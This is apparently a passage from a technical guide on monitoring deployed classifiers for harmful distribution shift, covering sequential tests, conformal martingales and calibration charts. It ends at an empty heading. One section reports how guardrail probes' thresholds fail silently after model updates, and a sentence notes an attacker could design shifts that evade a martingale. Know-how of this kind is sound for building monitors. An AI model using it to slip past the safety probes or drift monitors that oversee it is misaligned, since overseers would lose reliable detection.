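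The true accuracy could therefore be anywhere from about 87.4% to 92.6%. If it fell from 90% to 88%, a one-sided test at the 5% level would detect the change in only 44% of such samples. To detect a fall from p₀ to p₁ with 80% power (an 80% chance of an alarm), the team needs about this many labels:

n = [ (1.645 · √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.842 · √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₀ − p₁) ]²

To detect a fall in accuracy from 90% to 88%, the team needs about 1,470 labels if it knows the old accuracy exactly. If it estimates the old and new accuracy from separate samples, it needs about 3,000 labels in each.

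### What else the same labels can measure

The same labels can also measure coverage and calibration, if the team stored the scores and prediction sets. Large changes take few labels to detect. If the team raises an alarm when at most 84 of 100 prediction sets contain the true label, it will almost certainly notice a fall in coverage from 90% to 70%, with a false-alarm rate of about 4%. Even with 25 labels and an alarm at six or more misses, the team would detect that fall 81% of the time. A two-point fall from 90% would take about 1,470 labels to detect, whether in coverage or accuracy.

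The two-class belt classifier shows how much the choice of measure matters. When someone lowers the temperature from 1 to 0.5, its crack scores of 0.8 and 0.2 become 0.94 and 0.06. The last column gives the approximate number of labels needed for 80% power, if the team knows the old values:

| Measure | Before | After | Labels needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 80% | 80% | No number is enough |
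| Brier score | 0.32 | 0.36 | 1,200 |
| Mean confidence minus accuracy | 0 | 14 points | 50 |
| Coverage with a frozen threshold | 100% | 80% | 8 |

The Brier score changes little because the sharper scores improve it on the 80% of parts that the classifier gets right and worsen it on the rest. The gap between mean confidence and accuracy is much more sensitive here, although overconfidence on some parts can cancel underconfidence on others and leave the gap small.

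ECE is a poor choice for small samples. With 500 labels split evenly into ten bins, a perfectly calibrated model that is right about 90% of the time in every bin would still have an ECE of about 3% by chance alone.

### A test that allows repeated checks

Labels usually arrive gradually, and a team will want to check the results as they come in. An ordinary confidence bound is valid for only one check, at a sample size fixed in advance. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2022), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, simulated recomputing such a bound as data accumulate. The bound was supposed to fail 10% of the time, but the share of runs in which it had failed at least once quickly exceeded 10%. A Bonferroni correction fixes this but makes the bound looser than necessary.

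Podkopaev and Ramdas use a confidence sequence instead, which is a series of bounds that all hold at once with a stated probability. Their test works for any loss that has a fixed range, such as 0 to 1:

1. Choose a loss ℓ, a tolerance ε for how much it may rise, and a limit δ on the probability of ever raising a false alarm.
2. Use labelled reference data to compute an upper bound U on the expected loss under normal conditions. Allow this bound to fail with probability δ/2.
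3. After each new label, compute a lower bound Lₜ on the average expected loss since deployment. Allow a probability of δ/2 that this bound ever fails.
4. Raise an alarm if Lₜ > U + ε.

A false alarm can occur only if at least one of the bounds fails, so its probability is at most δ however often the team checks. The inputs must be independent, but their distribution can keep changing.

The choice of loss determines what the test monitors. A loss of 1 for each wrong prediction monitors accuracy, and a loss of 1 for each prediction set that misses the true label monitors coverage. Half the Brier score can also be used because it always lies between 0 and 1, but log-loss cannot because it has no upper limit. ECE cannot be used either, because it is not an average of losses on individual inputs.

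Podkopaev and Ramdas monitored coverage on CIFAR-10 images with three levels of simulated fog. They used 1,000 labels to build prediction sets with a 90% target and another 1,000 to bound the normal miss rate. They tolerated a rise of five percentage points in the miss rate, and only the heaviest fog consistently raised an alarm. With a 95% target, the sets were larger and the fog did less harm.

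The guarantee makes the test conservative. In the paper's simulations with 1,000 reference labels, U was about 2.5 points above the measured error rate. If that gap were the same for a classifier with a measured error rate of 10% and a tolerance of five points, the test would not raise an alarm until the lower bound on the live error rate passed 17.5%.

The test also reacts slowly to late changes, because it averages over the whole period since deployment. If the error rate is 10% for the first 1,000 labels and then doubles to 20%, the average takes another 1,000 labels to reach 15%. Podkopaev and Ramdas suggest starting a new test at every time point and raising an alarm when any of the tests does. This gives a weaker guarantee, that the average time to a false alarm is at least 1/δ. To guarantee an average of at least 20,000 labels before a false alarm, δ has to be 0.00005.

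### Betting on the current loss

Timans, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift*, monitor the current expected loss instead of its average since deployment. Their method treats monitoring as a bet against the claim that the expected loss is at most ε, which here is a fixed limit. The bettor starts with a wealth of 1 and updates it after each loss zₜ:

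Mₜ = Mₜ₋₁ · (1 + λₜ · (zₜ − ε))

The size of the bet, λₜ, can depend only on earlier losses. As long as the expected loss stays at or below ε, no betting strategy can increase wealth on average, and the probability that it ever reaches 1/δ is at most δ. The method raises an alarm when wealth reaches 1/δ.

Suppose the team wants coverage of at least 90%, so ε is 0.1, and always bets with λ = 2. Each miss multiplies wealth by 2.8, and each covered label multiplies it by 0.8. At exactly 90% coverage, the average multiplier is 0.1 × 2.8 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 1, so the bet is fair. If coverage is 70%, wealth typically grows by about 16% per label and reaches 10 (the alarm level for δ = 0.1) after about 15 labels. If an error rate of 10% rises only to 12%, even the best fixed bet takes about 1,100 labels to reach 10.

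These figures assume that the change happens when monitoring starts. Over 100 labels at 90% coverage, a constant bet of 2 would typically reduce wealth from 1 to less than 0.0001. If coverage then fell to 70%, wealth would take about 64 labels to return to 1. Timans and colleagues therefore set the bet from recent losses and stop betting when the average loss is at or below ε. They also use a sliding window to discard old data, which speeds up detection but gives misleading runs of losses more influence.

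The method was tested on satellite images of buildings and land use. The classifier was trained on the first 11 years of images, and the monitor then received labelled images from the last five years, one at a time. Among the methods that controlled false alarms, betting had the shortest delays. An alarm based directly on the running average of losses was faster but went off too early for some of the monitored score thresholds. The method needs a label after every prediction, and it monitors each threshold separately, so the false-alarm guarantee does not cover all of them jointly.

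### A control chart for calibration

A CUSUM chart limits the effect of a long normal period in another way, by never letting the accumulated evidence fall below zero. The CUSUM described earlier monitored a classifier's scores without labels, but Franck, Driscoll and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts*, use one to check probabilities against outcomes. Their chart applies to binary outcomes, such as whether a part is cracked.

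The team first recalibrates the model, then specifies the kind of miscalibration that it wants to detect:

alternative odds = a · (predicted odds)ᵇ

With a = 2 and b = 1, the chart tests for events whose true odds are twice as high as predicted. With a = 1 and b = ½, it tests for overconfidence. For example, when the predicted probability is 0.9, or odds of 9 to 1, the alternative is that the true odds are 3 to 1, or a probability of 0.75.

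For each prediction p with an alternative probability q, the chart works as follows:

1. When the outcome is known, compute W = ln(q/p) if the event happened and W = ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)) if it did not.
2. Update the chart with Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + W).
3. Simulate several thousand outcomes on the assumption that p is correct, and apply the same update to each. Set the alarm limit so that only a small share α of the simulated values exceed it.
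4. Raise an alarm if Sₜ exceeds the limit. Otherwise, carry forward the simulated values below the limit and repeat with the next prediction.

Suppose the chart is set to detect a doubling of the odds, and the model gives a part a 0.2 chance of being cracked. Doubling the odds gives an alternative probability of one third. A crack then adds 0.51 to the chart, and a sound part subtracts 0.18. If 20% of such parts are cracked, the average change is negative, so the chart stays near zero. If a third are cracked, the chart rises by about 0.05 per part on average.

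Franck and colleagues simulated the chart with α = 0.005, which should produce a false alarm about every 200 time points. In the simulations, the average was between 205 and 234 time points. When the true odds were twice those predicted, the chart took an average of 37 time points to raise an alarm with one outcome per time point, and 20 with three. For overconfidence with b = ½, it took an average of 28 time points with one outcome and 16 with three.

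They then trained an image network to distinguish vehicles from animals in CIFAR-10. Its raw scores were extremely overconfident. Their recalibration converts a score of 0.99 to a probability of about 0.66. The chart rose immediately when applied to the raw scores, but with the recalibrated probabilities it gave no alarm across 7,500 images.

A second test left birds and planes out of both the training and the recalibration data. The chart raised no alarm during the first 3,500 images, which also contained neither. Birds and planes then made up half the images, and an alarm went off at the 33rd of these. This was fast, especially as α was only 0.00001. The case study gives no accuracy figures. The network probably made more mistakes on kinds of object it had never seen, so an accuracy chart might have caught the change too.

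A chart can miss a change if it is set up to detect the wrong kind of miscalibration. In the second test, the charts for overconfidence and higher odds detected the change, while those for underconfidence and lower odds missed it. A team that doesn't know what to expect should run all four and allow for the additional false alarms. With more than two classes, it could treat "the top prediction is correct" as the event and confidence as its probability, but this would monitor only confidence calibration.

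### Conformal test martingales

The tests so far look for a rise in a particular loss or a particular kind of miscalibration. A conformal test martingale looks for any sign that new labelled inputs no longer resemble the old ones. For each new input, it works as follows:

1. Compute the nonconformity score of the true label.
2. Find the share of all scores so far that are at least as high, breaking ties at random. This share is the conformal p-value. A low value means that the label fits the model's output unusually badly.
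3. Bet on the next p-value and update the wealth.

If the data are exchangeable, each p-value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1 and is independent of the previous ones, so nobody can expect to profit from betting on them. One simple bet multiplies wealth by 1.5 − p. This multiplier averages 1 under exchangeability, so the probability that wealth ever grows a hundredfold is at most 1%. But if the reference set is large and every new score falls in the worst half of the old ones, the multipliers are all between 1 and 1.5, and wealth typically grows more than a hundredfold after about 22 labels.

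Unlike an accuracy test, a martingale responds to the scores of correct predictions as well as wrong ones, so a temperature change can set it off while accuracy stays the same. But its growing wealth does not measure how much harm a change does, and Podkopaev and Ramdas found that martingales can miss slow or early changes.

#### What WATCH adds

An ordinary conformal martingale can raise an alarm just because the mix of inputs has changed. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) adjusts for this by reweighting old examples when computing each p-value. If simple parts rise from 50% to 75% of the parts on the belt, each old simple part gets a weight of 1.5 and each old hard part gets a weight of 0.5. If the relation between inputs and labels is unchanged and the weights are right, the p-values are evenly spread again and the betting is fair.

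In practice, WATCH has to estimate the weights. It trains a classifier to distinguish new inputs from old ones and updates it as more arrive. A second martingale, which uses only the inputs, determines when to start this adjustment. Together, the two martingales also suggest a cause:

| Martingale on inputs only | Weighted martingale | Suggested cause |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm | No alarm | Mild covariate shift that the weights correct |
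| Alarm | Alarm | Covariate shift too severe to correct |
| No alarm | Alarm | Concept shift |

This diagnosis assumes that the model has not changed. If someone changes the temperature, the nonconformity scores change but the inputs do not, so WATCH could misclassify a serving change as concept shift. An alarm from both martingales could also mean that the weights are inaccurate, or that the inputs and their relation to the labels have both changed.

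Prinster and colleagues tested WATCH on CIFAR-10 images with altered brightness. When just under half the images had the mildest alteration, the ordinary martingale quickly raised an alarm and WATCH did not. When 70% had the most severe alteration, WATCH raised one too.

They also measured delays after a concept shift, but on three regression datasets, where models predict quantities instead of classes. With a 1% limit on the chance of ever raising a false alarm, WATCH took an average of 116, 190 and 173 observations to detect the shift. Podkopaev and Ramdas's test, applied to coverage, took 537, 603 and 803. Much of the difference disappeared with versions of both methods that allow occasional false alarms. WATCH then took 102, 156 and 143 observations, and the restarting version of the coverage test took 111, 154 and 193. The restarting version is slower to compute because its workload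 grows with the square of the number of observations.

### When labels are scarce or late

Sequential tests can use labels that arrive late, but they cannot detect a change until enough of those labels have arrived. Suppose a team gets 20 labels a day, each a month after the prediction. In the betting example, a fall in coverage to 70% takes about 15 labels to detect, so the alarm comes about a month after the change. A rise in the error rate from 10% to 12% takes about 1,100 labels, which adds about 55 days to that month.

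The team also needs to know how it selected the inputs to label. Suppose it sends reviewers the 20% of inputs on which the model is least confident, and the model is right on 60% of those and 95% of the rest. Overall accuracy is 88%, but an estimate from the reviewers' labels alone would be 60%. To estimate overall accuracy correctly, the team can also label a random sample of the other inputs and weight each group's accuracy by its share of the traffic.

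Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024), in *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, adapt Podkopaev and Ramdas's test for teams that get no labels during deployment. They train a second model on older labelled data to predict the size of the main model's error on each input, and they flag the input as a likely large error if the prediction is above a cut-off. They use a separate labelled set to choose the cut-off that catches as many large errors as possible while keeping false flags below 20% of all flags. During deployment, the test raises an alarm when the share of flagged inputs has clearly risen.

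The false-alarm guarantee holds only if inputs with small errors are flagged no more often than they were in the labelled data. A team can't check this without new labels. Like any check without labels, the method also misses concept shift that leaves the inputs unchanged.

Amoukou and colleagues tested the method on US census data, with models that predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. They trained each model on one state's 2014 data and then gave it data from other states and years, starting at the 3,300th input. The method detected 48% of the harmful shifts, and only 1.9% of its alarms were false. The average alarm came at input 3,727, or 427 inputs after the shift. A simpler version that averaged the predicted errors detected only 1% of the harmful shifts, and its average alarm came at input 4,945.

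A small number of new labels removes the need for this assumption. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, use another model to label the remaining inputs, then correct its bias with the true labels:

estimated loss = synthetic loss on unlabelled inputs + (true loss − synthetic loss) on labelled inputs

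Suppose the synthetic labels give an error rate of 12% on 1,500 unlabelled parts. On 100 other parts, they give 10%, but the true labels give 16%. The corrected estimate adds this 6-point difference to the 12%, which makes 18%. The estimate is right on average however bad the synthetic labels are, provided that the labelled and unlabelled inputs come from the same distribution. Zhang and colleagues use it in a sequential test like Podkopaev and Ramdas's, so the false-alarm guarantee doesn't depend on the quality of the synthetic labels.

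In their experiments, each time step brought one true label and 15 unlabelled inputs. The table shows when the true loss exceeded the limit and when each method typically raised an alarm:

| Task and loss | Limit exceeded | With synthetic labels | True labels only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy CIFAR-10 images, error rate | 600 | 760 | 800 |
| Noisy CIFAR-10 images, half the Brier score | – | 760 | 790 |
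| Language model answering questions, error rate | 280 | 500 | 530 |

The synthetic labels shortened the delay by about 30 to 40 steps. In the first task, a method that used no true labels raised no alarm during the test. Zhang and colleagues generally allowed a 25% chance of ever raising a false alarm, and a stricter limit would make all these delays longer.

The savings depend on how well the synthetic losses track the true ones. Zhang and colleagues multiply the synthetic terms by a factor that they adjust from past data. With the best factor, n true labels and N unlabelled inputs, the variance of the estimate falls to this fraction of its value with true labels alone:

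1 − ρ² / (1 + n/N)

Here ρ is the correlation between the synthetic and true losses. With one true label for every 15 unlabelled inputs, a correlation of 0.5 makes each true label as informative as about 1.3 true labels used alone, and a correlation of 0.9 makes it as informative as about 4. In the question-answering task, the alarm came at step 509 on average when a small model supplied the synthetic labels and at step 450 when GPT-4.1 did.

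A model can supply the synthetic labels for its own predictions, as in the Brier score test in the table. This would not work for accuracy, because the labels would always match the predicted classes and the synthetic error rate would be zero. The Brier score still varies with the model's confidence, so it can inform the estimate.

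## Telling harmful score changes from harmless ones

An alarm shows that something has changed, but not whether anyone is worse off. Accuracy can be flat or falling, and the scores can be still or moving. All four combinations occur:

| | Scores still | Scores moving |
|---|---|---|
| **Accuracy flat** | The inputs change, but the model handles the new ones equally well | The predictions hold, but a threshold may fail |
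| **Accuracy falling** | The correct labels change and the inputs do not | The inputs become harder to classify |

Moving scores with flat accuracy are the hardest to interpret, because the same movement can ruin one system and leave another unaffected.

### Accuracy falls and the scores stay still

A frozen classifier's scores cannot change if its inputs stay the same, even if the correct labels change. On the belt, accuracy fell from 80% to 74% when the factory tightened its standard, but the scores did not change.

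In *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems*, Solozobov (2026) ran the same test on 1.37 million Lending Club loans from an 11-year period. One simulated change altered the borrowers' features, another altered the relation between features and outcomes, and a third altered both. Four monitors compared the scores, features, entropy and confidences with a reference period. Altering the features raised the population stability index by up to 1.84 for the features and 0.92 for the scores; the usual alarm level is 0.2. When only the relation between features and outcomes changed, all four monitors gave exactly the same readings as before in every time window.

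The combined change altered the features in the same way as the features-only change, so these monitors, which don't use labels, could not tell the two apart. We should expect the same on any dataset. An alarm from such a monitor therefore cannot show whether the relation between inputs and labels has also changed.

Solozobov suggests that disagreement between several models could reveal concept drift. This helps only if at least one model has learned from recent labels, because a pure concept shift doesn't change the disagreement between frozen models. Labels take 30 to 180 days to arrive in fraud detection and 12 to 36 months in consumer credit.

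Pure concept shift is an extreme case. A new kind of fraud usually changes the transactions too, so a score monitor may be able to detect it. But the size of the score change may still be a poor measure of how many predictions are now wrong.

### The inputs change and the scores stay still

A conformal test martingale tests, by betting, whether the p-values of the true labels are evenly spread. Because it uses labels, it can detect concept shift. But *Conformal Blindness* (Hallberg Szabadváry, 2026) constructs a very large change that no such martingale can detect.

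In the example, the task is to predict a quantity y from a single input x. At first, both follow bell curves with mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is 0.5. For a given x, y then has mean x/2 and variance 0.75. The score is the true density of y given x, so it depends only on the distance between y and x/2.

Now suppose the mean of x moves to 20 and the mean of y moves to 10. On a plot, the old and new data form two completely separate clusters. But for any given x, the new centre of y is:

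10 + (x − 20)/2 = x/2

The distances from x/2 have the same distribution as before, so the p-values stay evenly spread. A much smaller shift, to a mean of 2 for both, moves the centre to x/2 + 1. In a simulation with 10,000 examples after that shift, the martingale's wealth passed 10²⁵⁵.

The construction has two conditions: for every x, the mean of y and the variance of y must both be the same as before. If the variances and the correlation ρ stay fixed, the second condition holds automatically, and the first holds whenever:

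change in mean of y = ρ · (σ_y / σ_x) · change in mean of x

Here σ_x and σ_y are the standard deviations. The factor is 0.5 in the example, so the means can move any distance along a line of slope 0.5.

The martingale's "blindness" to this change is less serious than the word suggests. The p-values are still evenly distributed, so the martingale raises no alarm, but the forecaster's prediction intervals are therefore still valid, and they are no wider than before. The change is a covariate shift for a model that is right everywhere, including on inputs it has never seen. A network trained only on inputs near 0 would probably make larger errors near 20, and the p-values would then no longer be evenly distributed.

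Hallberg Szabadváry leaves open whether such shifts exist for the scores used in practice, and thinks perfect cases may be rare or impossible for flexible models. An attacker who knew the score and the original distribution might be able to design such a shift. Adding a score that measures how far the data lie from their usual centre detects the shift in the example, but the resulting alarm is about a change that did no harm.

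For classifiers with three or more classes, uniform p-values protect coverage but not accuracy. Suppose the true label always has a softmax score of 0.40. Last month the other two classes scored 0.30 each, so every prediction was right. This month one scores 0.59 and the other 0.01, so every prediction is wrong. The true label's score is the same in both months, so a martingale that bets on it can't detect the change. Coverage is also 100% in both months if the conformal threshold is 0.60 on one minus the softmax score. An accuracy chart would show the fall from 100% to zero. The change would also show up in mean confidence, which rises from 0.40 to 0.59, and in set size, which rises from one label to two. This can't happen with only two classes, because the true label's score then determines whether it ranks first.

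### The ranking holds and a threshold fails

Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, measured what happens to a guardrail probe's threshold when the model underneath it changes. A guardrail probe is an activation probe, like those Khatri tested, that flags a prompt as harmful if its score reaches a threshold. Shire and Kim trained linear probes and set each threshold to flag 1% of benign prompts. They then replaced the language model with a later public version, keeping the probe and threshold fixed. They tested 16 updates, two of them on two sets of prompts, for a total of 18 comparisons.

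The false-positive rate, the share of benign prompts that the probe flags, at least doubled in ten comparisons and fell by more than half in one. The largest rise, from 1.01% to 15.12%, came when the version of Mistral-7B trained to follow instructions replaced the base version. A service with 100,000 benign prompts a day would go from about 1,000 false alarms a day to about 15,000. In that comparison, the AUROC fell by only 0.0058, from 0.917 to 0.911, and no other comparison changed it more.

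If an update raises all the scores by the same amount, AUROC doesn't change, but more benign prompts reach the threshold. If the benign scores follow a bell curve, a threshold that 1% of them exceed is 2.33 standard deviations above their mean. Raising every score by 1.3 standard deviations would put about 15% of them above it.

Changes in the spread of scores affect the false-positive rate too. In 63 comparisons at various layers of the models, Shire and Kim took the benign scores from before each update and rescaled them to have the new mean and standard deviation. This reproduced the change in the false-positive rate to within a factor of 1.5 in 90.5% of comparisons, against 73.0% when they adjusted only the mean. Among the 22 comparisons where the rate had clearly moved, the figures were 77.3% and 40.9%.

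#### What accuracy would have shown

The stable measure in this study was AUROC, not accuracy. At a fixed threshold, accuracy depends on the share b of prompts that are benign:

accuracy = b · (1 − false-positive rate) + (1 − b) · detection rate

The detection rate is the share of harmful prompts that the probe flags. In the Mistral update above, it rose from 39.6% to 79.1%. The one update that made the probe flag far less was from version 0.1 to 0.2 of Mistral-7B-Instruct. There the detection rate fell from 73.8% to 36.5%, and the false-positive rate fell to about a twentieth of its old value. If that rate started at exactly 1%, accuracy would have changed as follows:

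| Share of benign prompts | Base to instruction-tuned | Instruct 0.1 to 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 69.3% → 82.0% | 86.4% → 68.2% |
| 74% | 83.5% → 83.4% | 92.4% → 83.4% |
| 99% | 98.4% → 84.8% | 98.7% → 99.3% |

The same fifteenfold rise in false alarms could therefore appear as an improvement, a collapse or no change. The bottom right entry is the most worrying. Most chatbot traffic is probably benign, and on such traffic accuracy would have improved slightly while the share of harmful prompts the probe missed rose from 26% to 64%.

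#### Which checks found the damage

Shire and Kim compared several checks on the first seven updates. They tested probes at every second layer, which gave 156 cases, and counted a case as damaged if the false-positive rate had at least doubled or fallen by at least half. About two thirds of the cases were damaged.

| Check after the update | Damaged cases flagged | Undamaged cases cleared |
|---|---|---|
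| AUROC fell by at least 0.05 or ended below 0.70 | 1.9% | 100% |
| Average thresholded confidence | 47.9% | over 89.8% |
| False-positive rate estimated from mean and spread | 91.8% | 89.8% |
| Count of stored benign prompts above the threshold | 93.6% | 88.6% |
| KS test on the benign scores | 96.6% | 54.3% |

None of these checks needs new labels. The last four run stored benign prompts through the updated model, and the AUROC rule also uses stored harmful ones. Even the direct count is sometimes wrong, probably because 1% of 1,000 stored prompts is only ten, and a count that small varies a lot by chance.

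The KS test detected the most damage, but it also responds to score changes far from the threshold. Its false alarms would matter more to a team whose updates were usually harmless. If ten of 100 updates did damage, the KS test would flag nearly all ten, along with about 41 of the 90 harmless ones. The estimated rate would flag about nine harmful updates and about nine harmless ones.

Resetting the threshold on stored benign prompts brought the average false-positive rate to within about 2% of its target in all nine comparisons tested, but it did not always restore detection. After the base Mistral update, the reset probe caught 35.1% of harmful prompts, down from 39.6%.

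The size of the problem varied with the kind of system. In the first nine comparisons, mostly updates from a base model to an instruction-tuned one, eight false-positive rates at least doubled. In the other nine, between later stages or versions of tuned models, only three rates moved by a factor of two. The two groups also differed in how the models read the prompts, so the kind of update may not be the reason. With a looser false-positive target of 5%, the number of rates that moved by a factor of two fell from 11 of 18 to six.

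### The scores move and nothing fails

In *CHOIR*, Rafe and Das (2026) report a case in which the scores shifted harmlessly. They used Texas crash records to build prediction sets for how badly a driver was hurt, on a five-level scale. They trained the model on crashes from 2017–2021, set the threshold on crashes from 2022–2023 to target 90% coverage, and then tracked coverage across nearly 1.2 million crashes in 2024 and 2025.

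Coverage averaged 0.900 over the two years and stayed within 0.9 percentage points of the target every month. But the p-values of the recorded injury levels deviated from a uniform distribution by up to 0.021, more than chance would explain, so the new crashes were not exchangeable with the old ones. With roughly 49,000 crashes a month, the standard error of monthly coverage is only about 0.14 points. A deviation of half a point is therefore clear evidence of a change, though few users of the prediction sets would notice it.

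Rafe and Das also ran a betting score similar to a martingale, restarting it each month. The score crossed its review threshold in three of those months, although coverage in each was within 0.6 points of the target. They suspected a seasonal effect, so they compared each month with the same calendar month in earlier years, but the score crossed the threshold again. Because its false-alarm rate is unknown, they treat the crossings as reasons for a review, not as proof of a shift.

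The sets had coverage near 90% on average, but much lower coverage in some counties and groups. In a separate test, the model was trained on 200 Texas counties and one threshold was applied to 54 others. Coverage over all the held-out crashes was 88.0%, but it was 66.3% in the median county and 37.2% in the worst. Dallas County kept the average high because it supplied half the crashes and had 91.7% coverage. Differences between counties are only part of the explanation, because even in a random test sample from the whole state, a single threshold covered only 37.4% of drivers who were not wearing an available seat belt.

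Dubey and Huo (2026), in *Certified Adaptive Refresh*, made the contrast between movement and harm exact. They simulated streams of true-label scores and changed them partway through, using three increasing functions that never moved a score across the conformal threshold. Every set that had missed its label still missed it, and every set that had covered it still did. One monitor was a conformal test martingale. The other was a betting test of whether misses exceeded an allowed rate. The table gives the largest gap between the old and new cumulative distributions and the share of streams with an alarm:

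| Largest gap | Martingale on scores | Test on misses |
|---|---|---|
| 0.095 | 14.2% | 0.3% |
| 0.225 | 96.4% | 0.3% |
| 0.425 | 96.9% | 0.3% |

The martingale's alarms were correct, since the scores had changed, but they were useless to someone who cared only about misses at that threshold. The test on misses was also better at detecting slight harm. When the miss rate rose from 10% to 12.3%, it raised an alarm in 60.3% of streams, compared with 34.3% for the martingale.

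However, whether a change is harmless depends on how the scores are used. A gap of 0.425 means that at some other threshold, coverage would have changed by 42.5 percentage points. A second team that used the same scores with a different threshold, or treated them as probabilities, could have had a serious problem.

### The scores move and accuracy falls

Almost any monitor works when accuracy and scores change together, as they did for the satellite images under cloud, where accuracy fell by 50 points. A team would most like a signal that changes before the predictions fail.

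Szandala and Raczkowski (2026), in *Does the Explanation Drift Before the Guarantee?*, looked for an early warning of coverage failure in classifiers of graphs (networks of nodes joined by edges). In their simulations, a classifier could recognise one class from either of two patterns of edges. If the first pattern slowly disappears, the predictions stay right because the second is still there. An explanation method, which estimates how much the classifier relies on each edge, immediately shows the switch to the second pattern. They monitored this reliance without labels and compared when it raised alarms with when coverage failed.

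The alarm came a median of 13 time steps early when nodes disappeared and 9 steps early when edges thinned out. When edges were rerouted through new nodes, it came 14 steps late. When both patterns vanished at once, there was no warning, as expected. The warnings also depended on the classifier having a real alternative to the first pattern. Of 30 trained models, 18 kept an accuracy of at least 96% without that pattern. For those 18, the warning about disappearing nodes came 29 steps early. For the other 12, there was typically no warning.

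The monitor raised no alarm in 30 runs with a harmless change. It also raised none in 30 runs where the background edges became denser, although coverage failed in every one. It missed these failures because the classifier was still relying on the same edges. Two statistics that described only the structure of the graphs detected nearly all of them, but at the default alarm level, one of these statistics also raised an alarm in 87% of the harmless runs.

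### Online methods can hide a change

Coverage is a good test of harm only if the threshold is fixed. Online conformal methods adjust the threshold as labels arrive. The best known is adaptive conformal inference, which Gibbs and Candès introduced in 2021. As *Practical Advantages of Online Conformal Prediction for Data Streams* (2026) explains, it uses observed coverage errors to adjust a working error rate a, and it guarantees long-run coverage under any shift. After each label, the update is:

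aₜ₊₁ = aₜ + γ · (α − missₜ)

Here α is the target error rate, γ is a step size, and missₜ is 1 if the set missed the true label and 0 otherwise. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.01, a miss lowers the working rate by 0.009, which makes the next sets larger, and a covered label raises it by 0.001. These changes cancel out when the sets miss one label in ten, so coverage returns to about 90% however bad the model has become.

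Dubey and Huo compared an online method with a fixed threshold on identical scores. A small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, scored the ten options of exam questions, and partway through, the questions switched from a mix of subjects to a single one:

| Questions after the switch | Misses, fixed | Misses, online | Labels per set, fixed | Labels per set, online |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same mix as before | 12.6% | 10.1% | 8.63 | 8.84 |
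| Computer science | 23.6% | 10.2% | 7.71 | 8.54 |
| Philosophy | 48.6% | 10.7% | 5.65 | 8.89 |

With the fixed threshold, philosophy questions raised the miss rate almost fourfold. With the online method, the miss rate rose by only 0.6 points and the size of the sets barely changed. Accuracy would have been little help either, because it was only 13.2% and had almost no room to fall before reaching the 10% expected from guessing.

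People who used the online method's sets may not have been harmed, since they received about as many options as before and the sets missed about as often. But any other part of the system that applied a fixed threshold to the same scores would have had no such protection, and the coverage chart would not have shown this. The working error rate would be better to plot, since it has to change when the method compensates. A team can also apply the old fixed threshold to the same scores in the background and record its misses.

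### Coverage can collapse on a harmless change

The opposite problem arises when a model is almost certain about nearly all its calibration examples. The true labels then have nonconformity scores close to zero, so the threshold is close to zero too. Suppose the threshold is 0.0001, so that a label needs a softmax score of at least 0.9999 to be included in a prediction set. If the model's confidence falls to 0.999 on every input, every set is empty and coverage is zero, although every prediction may still be right. With two classes, raising the temperature from 1 to 1.33 is enough to lower confidence from 0.9999 to 0.999.

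Szandala and Raczkowski had this problem with their graph classifiers. Harmless changes lowered coverage to as low as about 37%, 53 points below the target. They avoided it by making the calibration examples vary in difficulty, which gave a median threshold of 0.018. With no other change, using graphs of 100 nodes instead of 25 raised the threshold to 0.132. Even with the more varied examples, coverage was unsteady in seven of the 30 harmless runs.

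A team with labels can tell which kind of coverage loss it has by adding the top class to every empty set and measuring coverage again. If coverage returns to its old level, the true labels still rank first and the threshold was too strict. If coverage stays low, the model is missing labels that it used to get right. Even the mild kind of loss makes more work for people if the system sends them every empty set.

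## Choosing the monitors and responding to an alarm

The right monitors depend on how the rest of the system uses the classifier's output. The table lists the main uses, what to monitor for each besides accuracy, and what that monitoring requires.

| Use of the output | Add to accuracy | Labels | Computing | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted label, all errors equally serious | Nothing | About 1,470 to detect a fall from 90% to 88% | Almost none | At the rate the team sets |
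| Predicted label, and answers must stay consistent | Flips between versions | None | Runs both versions on the same inputs | Common, because many flips do no harm |
| Predicted label, some errors worse than others | Accuracy for each class | A separate sample for each class | Almost none | More, because each class has its own test |
| Scores as probabilities | Confidence minus accuracy, and calibration for each class | About 50 for a gap of 14 points, many more for small gaps | Stored scores | ECE is above zero by chance in small samples |
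| A score threshold | The share of inputs beyond it, and the error rate on each side | None for the share | Stored scores | A harmless change in the mix of inputs also moves the share |
| Prediction sets | Coverage, set size and the share of empty sets | About 100 for a fall in coverage from 90% to 70%, none for set size | Stored scores | Harder inputs enlarge sets even when coverage holds |

Accuracy is enough only in the first row, and only with a large random sample. In the other rows, the extra monitors can reuse the same labels, so they require little more than storage.

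A set-size alarm should respond to changes in both directions. *Predicted Class Correction* (2026) reports what happened when a threshold set on clean ImageNet photographs met corrupted ones:

| Corruption | Coverage | Labels per set | Empty sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness, severity 3 | 84.1% | 1.35 | 6.3% |
| Brightness, severity 5 | 74.6% | 1.36 | 10.3% |
| Defocus blur, severity 3 | 50.0% | 1.15 | 26.8% |
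| Contrast, severity 5 | 5.3% | 0.32 | 75.7% |

An alarm that responds only to large sets would miss the contrast failure. Average set size also barely differs between the two brightness levels, although coverage is 9.5 points lower at the higher level. Empty sets and large sets can cancel out in the average, so the share of empty sets needs its own chart.

Teams can use existing software to monitor labelled data. For example, the Python library MAPIE implements Podkopaev and Ramdas's test. Its guide, *Detect harmful shifts with RiskMonitoring*, demonstrates the test on a classifier whose normal error rate has an upper bound of 8.0%. The alarm goes off when the lower bound on the live error rate passes 13.0%. On simulated streams of 800 labelled inputs, the monitor detected a sudden shift and a slow drift, and raised no alarm on stable data. With these settings it tracks only accuracy, so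 it would miss a score threshold that stopped working while accuracy stayed the same.

### Finding the cause of an alarm

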